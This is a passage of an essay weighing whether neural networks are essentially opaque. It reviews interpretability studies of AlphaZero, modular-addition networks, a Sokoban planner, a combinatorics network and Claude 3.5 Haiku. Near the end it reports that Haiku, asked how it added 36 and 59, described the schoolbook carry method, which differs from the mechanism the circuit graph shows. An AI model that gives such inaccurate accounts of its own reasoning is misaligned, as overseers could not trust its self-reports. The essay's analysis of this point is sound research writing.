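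Shane Denson, responding to a later paper by Fazi on language models, raised an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson argued that we could have no evidence that something was a language unless we could translate much of it, so the idea of a completely untranslatable scheme of concepts makes no sense. Fazi answers in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that these models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. Davidson's argument doesn't seem decisive against her, because researchers can have evidence that a pattern of activations matters without being able to translate it, by removing it and seeing what the network stops doing. But that experiment is also a first step towards finding out what the pattern is for.

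### Whose categories are they?

Even if researchers isolate and label a feature, the label might reflect their own way of dividing up the world. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a project in which Anthropic researchers traced how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers grouped features by hand into clusters with names like "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues borrow the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's warning that people can impose categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries.

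Experiments can reduce this danger. If a cluster labelled "Texas" represents Texas, changing the cluster should change the answer in a predictable way. An arbitrary label would usually fail this test, but a label that passes can still be wrong in unusual cases.

Pafla and colleagues also illustrate what people gain when a system uses their categories. An imaginary clinic uses a points score to decide whether to send patients with chest pain straight to a heart specialist. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 point if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. The threshold is 2, so a 70-year-old with an abnormal trace falls short at 1.5, but a raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5. The staff can say exactly what changed the decision.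 A chatbot can cite the same factors, but nothing guarantees that changing one of them will have a definite effect.

They conclude that looking inside a language model rarely gives its everyday users anything they can act on. They also hold that people come to understand things by using them, which suggests that practice might teach people a machine's category even if nobody can define it. They don't argue that people could never learn such categories.

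### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a direction *v* in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse line from the same search, and looked for the smallest *v* such that

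v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step *t*

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred line and the worse one. "Smallest" means that the sizes of the numbers in *v* have the lowest total, which pushes most of them to zero. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer had only three neurons. Their activations are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 0, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 1, 1) along the worse line. If *v* must score the preferred line at least 1 higher at both steps, the smallest *v* is (1, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first neuron tracks. The main layer the researchers used has 16,384 neurons, and the resulting *v* has no name or description.

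Most of the candidates were of no use, so the researchers filtered them in several ways:

- **Late learning.** They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version's rating was 75 points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% in games between them.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished one in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
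- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each *v* from the main directions in the network's activations on grandmasters' games, and again from those on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive the last two filters. The high rejection rate is not a sign that most of AlphaZero's concepts are unlearnable, because the pupil at that stage was another network, and a candidate could also fail for being useless, already familiar or specific to one position.

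The novelty test is also indirect. It measures which patterns occur in the AlphaZero network's representations of grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom get to play.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles for most concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

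| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king, though it seems to waste time. White can then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, normally counted as a three-point loss, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

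All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is fairly weak. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and call it statistically significant. But if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18.

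The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as one of the networks had done. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think such experienced players would be less prone to this. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers split the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

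The results are some evidence that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts. They are almost no evidence about whether others are unlearnable, because the researchers selected for concepts that another learner could pick up. Scores fell on two concepts, but that is weak evidence that people can't learn them, since the players had only a few examples and no explanation.

The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. They described the one behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but said it wasn't clear exactly what its examples had in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. That player may have acquired part of a concept that nobody could define, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style.

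### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues remark that a truly novel concept may need a new term. Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, developed this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in the 2025 paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good word would be general enough to reuse in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

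In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

This shows that people can give a model a new word and use it to control what the model does. But length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so people were conveying their own concepts to the model. To understand an opaque network, people would have to learn concepts from the model, and a name alone wouldn't teach them. If someone named AlphaZero's bishop idea, chess players could discuss it more easily, but they would still have to study examples to learn what it meant. A new word may help people learn a concept they lack, but it can't make an unlearnable concept learnable.

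### Do capable learners find the same categories?

This may matter less if networks and people tend to arrive at the same categories. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, the pressure in a balloon affects the rest of the room, but the position of each molecule hardly does. Wentworth suggests that many different kinds of mind will therefore learn roughly the same summaries of the world.

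In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on similar representations of the world. They compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, checking whether pictures that an image model treated as similar had captions that a language model also treated as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the image models.

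The agreement was still small, with a best score of about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference. Similar models might also agree because people built them in similar ways and trained them on pictures and text that people had chosen. Agreement between two networks doesn't show that either agrees with people. The 30 recurrent networks reached perfect accuracy with different numbers of essential components, so equal performance doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, although they might still have used the same categories.

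AlphaZero is a better test of whether networks learn human concepts, because it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found "many strong correspondences" between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during training. This is good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without copying them, at least in a game where it has the same rules and goal as people.

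The two results are compatible, although the later search for new concepts seems to point the other way. McGrath's group looked for concepts that players already had, while Schut's group looked at positions where only a late version of AlphaZero found the best move. A program could share most human concepts and add others as it became stronger. In that case, the parts of a network responsible for superhuman performance would be the least likely to match existing human concepts. People might still be able to learn the additional concepts, even if they had not developed them on their own.

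## Small networks whose algorithms have been recovered

The strongest evidence that opacity is relative comes from trained networks that once seemed opaque but whose algorithms people have since worked out, sometimes in great detail. The best-known example is a network that performs addition.

### Addition on a circle

To add two numbers modulo 113, a person adds them and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 80 gives 140 − 113 = 27. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do such sums. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one had 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

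The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, as if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got almost all of those pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The algorithm places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, 3.19 degrees apart. To add 60 and 80, it adds their angles, 191.2 and 254.9 degrees. The total is 446.0 degrees, which is one full turn plus 86.0 degrees, the position of 27. A full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the algorithm needs no separate subtraction step.

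The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles indirectly. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the rules from school trigonometry are:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The middle of the network computes these two quantities approximately. The last set of weights then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

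cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, because the angle is then zero or a full turn.

With only this circle, 28 would score 0.998 and be hard to tell from 27. The network instead uses five circles on which the step between neighbours is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adds up the scores. For 60 + 80, if all five circles counted equally, three of the candidates would score as follows:

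| Candidate | ×14 | ×35 | ×41 | ×42 | ×52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Eight steps on the first circle make almost exactly one full turn, so that circle barely separates 35 from 27. The other circles distinguish the two numbers.

### Testing the account by removing parts

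The researchers found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Most of the possible waves were nearly absent from the network's weights. This suggested that the network used the circles, but it might still have relied on something else, so the researchers changed parts of it and measured the loss, a number that training reduces.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with the sines and cosines of a single circle described the activations well. Replacing those activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%.

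The fall is the most convincing result. If the network had depended on a mechanism that the account left out, removing that mechanism should have hurt performance. The part left out seems to have been mostly noise.

The account also explained the grokking, which could not be understood from the network's answers alone. The researchers measured how well the five circles worked alone at each stage of training and found that the circles had formed gradually over thousands of passes. The network's answers to new pairs improved suddenly only later, as training removed the remains of the memorised solution.

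Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues explained it about a year later, in January 2023. They write that the analysis took a lot of manual work. ARC's 432-weight network has roughly one five-hundredth as many weights as the network they analysed, yet nobody has fully explained it, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand.

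### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them used this algorithm, which they call the Clock. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was held constant, so that the attention step could only add the two numbers' positions together. The ordinary network seemed to use the Clock, while the other used a method nobody had described before, the Pizza.

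The Pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and finds the point halfway between them. On a clock face, for example, 4 and 16 are the same hour. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoints of 6 and 10 and of 7 and 9 lie between the centre and 8. All these midpoints are on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. But 5 and 11 also add up to 16, and their midpoint is the centre, where the lines for all the answers cross. Pairs that are opposite each other, or nearly so, therefore give a weak signal or none.

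This weakness gives the two algorithms different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. For single circles isolated in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

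Which of these algorithms a network learned could depend on small details. As the researchers gradually moved from fixed to ordinary attention, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The researchers left the others for later study.

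### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers by an overlapping group argue that these algorithms differ less than they first seemed to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions found by simpler layered networks as versions of a single strategy. It compares that strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number within a limited range can be identified from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

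Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to supply such clues, but the circles supply approximate ones. The circle with steps 14 times as large narrows the answer to 27 and numbers a few multiples of eight away from it, such as 19 and 35. The answer is the number that is a candidate on every circle. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for networks of several designs.

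Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons in hundreds of trained networks. They found that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention formed nearly identical patterns, in which the two numbers' positions are added as in the Pizza. The pattern also appeared in a network that Zhong's group had published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja's group concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

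They probably haven't ended the dispute. The conclusion rests on a simplified description of first-layer neurons, and Zhong's group measured clear differences in the networks' outputs. Greif would also point out that whether two procedures count as different algorithms depends partly on the level of description.

So researchers had to revise only the middle of an explanation that looked complete in 2023. In all the accounts, many of these networks place the numbers on several circles and add up cosines that reinforce one another at the right answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that generates images of the answers.

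Multiplication modulo a prime is an even clearer case of opacity that depended on the investigators' tools. Networks learned the task, but their weights seemed to contain waves of every frequency with no visible pattern, so researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, a few clear frequencies appeared.

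The network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The network learned to add the exponents on circles.

### A network that plans

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a maze onto targets, is a less tidy task than arithmetic. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without any programmed method for planning. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it was searching for a plan.

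The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. Researchers at FAR.AI found that many of these are "path channels", which represent a plan as a trail of squares with high activations. One of them, for example, has high activations on the squares from which a box should move down.

The network builds its plan in stages:

1. It marks short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the player.
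2. It extends the pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, either straight on or around a corner, until they meet an obstacle.
3. When a path fails, negative activations spread back along it and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

If two routes are equally good, a slightly larger weight can break the tie, for example in favour of down over right.

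To check the labels, the researchers erased what the network had stored in its channels from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Altering the channels for box and player movement made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, 88% of the time.

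Taufeeque and colleagues say they only "partially" reverse-engineered the network. They have no label for 21 of the 96 channels, and some of these seem to matter on harder puzzles. They also don't know why the plans tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. Still, they explained much of how a network plans, and planning is a more complicated skill than addition.

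### A new algorithm for mathematicians

In the cases above, the researchers recognised something they already partly knew. In *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) extracted from a network a procedure that, as far as they know, was new to mathematics.

Huang's team studied Dyck paths, which are staircase-shaped paths with equal numbers of up-steps (1) and right-steps (0) that never drop below the straight line from start to end. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another one, and mathematicians already had several recipes for computing it. The team trained a transformer on the 742,900 paths with 13 steps of each kind, without giving it any of these recipes. They then shrank the network to one attention head and 339,716 weights, and it still reached 100% accuracy.

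The attention head's weights show which parts of the input matter for each step of the output. The network attended first to the highest points of the path, then shifted to neighbouring positions, and almost completely ignored the up-steps. When the researchers blocked all attention to the up-steps, accuracy fell by only 1.5%. They also confirmed that the network keeps track of the path's height.

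The researchers used these patterns to write down a procedure they call the scaffolding map. In this procedure, imaginary workers start at the path's highest peaks and walk down both sides, reading off the steps, and more workers join at lower peaks as the level drops. The researchers then proved that it gives the same result as the zeta map for every Dyck path of any length.

The proof shows that the procedure is correct, but it doesn't show that the network follows it. Huang and colleagues say only that the network "appears" to carry it out, and they tested two of its features. Even so, people learned a new algorithm that they could understand.

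### From these networks to others

An optimist could argue by induction that the opacity of other networks is probably relative too, because people made these networks at least partly transparent without becoming a different kind of agent.

One reason for doubt is that the mathematics behind these tasks was already known. Trigonometry is centuries old, programmers have long known how to search for a path from both ends, and the zeta map was already defined. Researchers knew the right answers and roughly what a method for finding them might look like, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how to answer a legal question.

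But the Pizza algorithm and the scaffolding map were new, and the Sokoban network departs from textbook search by planning for each box separately. Knowing the mathematics wasn't enough for multiplication either, until someone chose the right transform. On the relative view, opacity should also depend on what investigators know. This reply is weaker for tasks that nobody can define exactly. All the cases here have one correct answer or a clear goal, so they provide little evidence about tasks that may have no compact theory to discover.

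Successful attempts to explain small networks are also more likely to be published than failed ones, so readers may not know how many attempts failed. Many of the published successes involve modular arithmetic, so they are closer to one success repeated than to a dozen separate ones.

This bias makes it impossible to estimate from published cases how often people succeed. The most informative figure is from Zhong's group, who trained many networks on one task and reported that most did not have circular embeddings. Some failures have been published, such as ARC's work on the 432-weight network and Google DeepMind's attempt to explain how a model recalls athletes' sports.

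No matter how many failures went unreported, one genuine success is enough to refute Duede's claim that people can't know which algorithm a deep network has learned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The most fundamental objection is that these networks may still be opaque, because two incompatible explanations of the same network can both pass every test.

A tiny hand-made network shows how this can arise. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(*a* + *b*), neuron 2 computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and the output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2:

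| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row. In the first, neuron 1 means "at least one" (any value above 0), neuron 2 means "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". In the second, neuron 1 already gives the answer, since it equals exactly 1 whenever the answer is 1, and neuron 2 is irrelevant.

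Running the network on 1, 1 while forcing neuron 1 to be 1 instead of 2 distinguishes the two readings. The second reading predicts that the output will change to 1. The output is actually 1 − 2 = −1, which matches the first reading's prediction that it would get no closer to a "yes".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that experiments of this kind don't always single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. Even when they tested only two candidate algorithms, both passed every such experiment, each in several places in the network. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations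 as incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Researchers have also given different explanations of larger toy networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to networks that learned other operations, such as combining permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later group studied networks trained in the same way and gave a different explanation, based on dividing the permutations into classes.

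Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, only useful for predicting and controlling the network. That is reasonable for an engineer fixing a particular fault but riskier for a safety inspector, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next input. Choosing the simplest explanation may not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other.

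A better reply is that many of the rival explanations may be the same explanation, found in different places or described at different levels. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to descriptions that stay too close to individual components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence in five small language models. They varied how common the words were and found 75 structurally different circuits. Yet connections specific to one circuit generally also worked for words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The test did detect differences in networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate methods.

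This doesn't always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not interchangeable, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) could help to distinguish real differences from superficial ones. It compares two networks' activations to estimate whether they use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what that algorithm is. In a trial on networks built to use known algorithms, it clearly separated those that sorted a list from those that counted its entries.

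Incompatible explanations of the same network are weak support for essential opacity. Méloux's group had every weight of their XOR network and could list all the candidate explanations, so they had too many rather than none. If no experiment on a network favours one algorithm over another, even a superhuman investigator could not pick the true one, and there may be no fact about which is true for people to miss.

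## Partial explanations of large language models

A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has only one task, and its correct answers are known. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and nobody has a list of them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, judge that methods for explaining these models are still far from explaining all their behaviour. But researchers have explained some behaviours of some models, and these cases show how far the successes with small networks carry over.

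### Who gets the drink?

In 2022 Kevin Wang and co-authors published an account of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Barez and colleagues count this work among the studies that extended the search for circuits to language models.

The model has 144 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang's group found that 26 of them are mostly responsible for the model's answer, and that together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes another group of heads attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

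The researchers tested the account by switching heads off. When they switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little began copying it instead, which complicated the account. Removing a part can therefore have a small effect even if the model normally relies on that part.

The circuit shows that people can find an algorithm inside a network trained on ordinary text. But Wang's group chose the task, knew the rule that solves it, and tested the model on many sentences with the same structure. Someone investigating why a chatbot gave a surprising answer usually has only one prompt and doesn't know what rule to look for.

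### A more readable replacement

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part and a block of neurons. Most of the neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the blocks' work with more readable units. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes what goes into a block and predicts what comes out, so it can replace the block in the calculation:

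a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ holds the activations that enter the block in layer ℓ, a_ℓ gives the activity of each of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the block's output. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also turns small positive numbers into zero. The second formula makes the transcoder "cross-layer" because it lets a feature in layer 1 contribute directly to the output of every later block. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as with a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

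The imitation is far from perfect. The normalised error in rebuilding Haiku's activations was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer research model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half the cases. They had left out the easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident.

### A graph for one prompt

The replacement is wrong half the time, which limits what it can explain, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each token draws on the same earlier tokens, to the same degree, as in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

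Freezing also lets readers trace each feature's input to earlier features, because the input becomes a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a weight. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.0 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.2, for a total input of 2.0.

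The researchers draw all these contributions as a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, which still leaves hundreds, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers still have to test it on Haiku itself. In the Dallas case, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the two-step route through Texas.

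Some of these tests are weaker than they look because the usual technique holds activations in a range of layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the technique does not guarantee.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that a language model writes rhyming poems by improvising one token at a time, choosing the rhyme only at the last word of the line. They asked the model Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

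The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then affected the last word of the line and some of the words before it. For example, they contributed to "like" through features that respond to comparisons.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature in Haiku at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words at the line break and activated one for "green", the likely ending changed too. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

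The researchers also activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In a couplet about a bot named Claude, for instance, activating "green" produced the line "who tried to be helpful and green". In another poem, activating "rabbit" produced a line about a timid hare.

This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes settles on a rhyme in advance. The graph specified both the word and the place, and changing that word in that place led the model to write a different line. How often this happens is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model often doesn't plan or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features. The 70% figure measures how well a plan inserted by researchers controls the line, not how often the model plans on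 its own.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can also add, so it can be compared directly with the small networks that learned addition on circles. For 36 + 59, one group of features represents the rough size of the numbers and gives a total of about 92. Another represents only the last digits. It includes a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which indicates a total ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

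When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The account is therefore roughly right but incomplete.

Some of the earlier findings carry over. Working out the last digit is addition modulo 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark separately found that language models represent numbers partly by their position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, much as the small networks do. But Haiku combines several rough rules, while the small networks used one method for every sum. Almost none of Haiku's features represent the full answer until the last few layers.

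The same rules also appear in contexts where nobody had looked for them. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a *Polymer* volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 is from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. An explanation that holds in a setting the researchers did not choose is much more valuable than one that fits a single prompt.

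When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows that Haiku used a different one. Haiku probably learned to give such answers from human explanations, separately from learning to add, so its description of its own method is poor evidence of how it adds.

### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Pafla and colleagues report the figure as about 35%, but a quarter is the estimate from the people who did the work. It is rough and subjective, and it depends on which prompts they chose. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, the published account covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

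The work is also slow. A trained person can spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting experiments to check that understanding. Each graph explains only one output token, so a 500-token reply would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six months of full-time work. The total would be lower in practice because many tokens would share mechanisms or be too trivial to study, but nobody could check a chatbot's output this way by hand.

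The graphs also have some systematic blind spots, which Ameisen and colleagues illustrate with their own failures:

| What the graph leaves out | Example | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Why attention draws on one token and not another | A multiple-choice question on the year the Second World War ended | A feature that marks option B as correct, but not how the model matched 1945 to the question |
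| Whatever the transcoder fails to imitate | A request for malware in jumbled letters, which the model refused | Almost nothing but error terms on the jumbled text, so nobody can trace the refusal to its source |
| Features that stayed inactive | An invented answer about a familiar name | Only active features, although the cause was the suppression of a "can't answer" feature |
| General concepts | Twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" | No single feature active on all twelve |

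A graph can also match a model's output but misrepresent how the model computes it. When a model is asked to complete a comparison between Zagreb in Croatia and Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder shows seven steps in a row in which Copenhagen features strengthen one another. A cross-layer transcoder merges them into one step, which is easier to read but may not be how the model does it.

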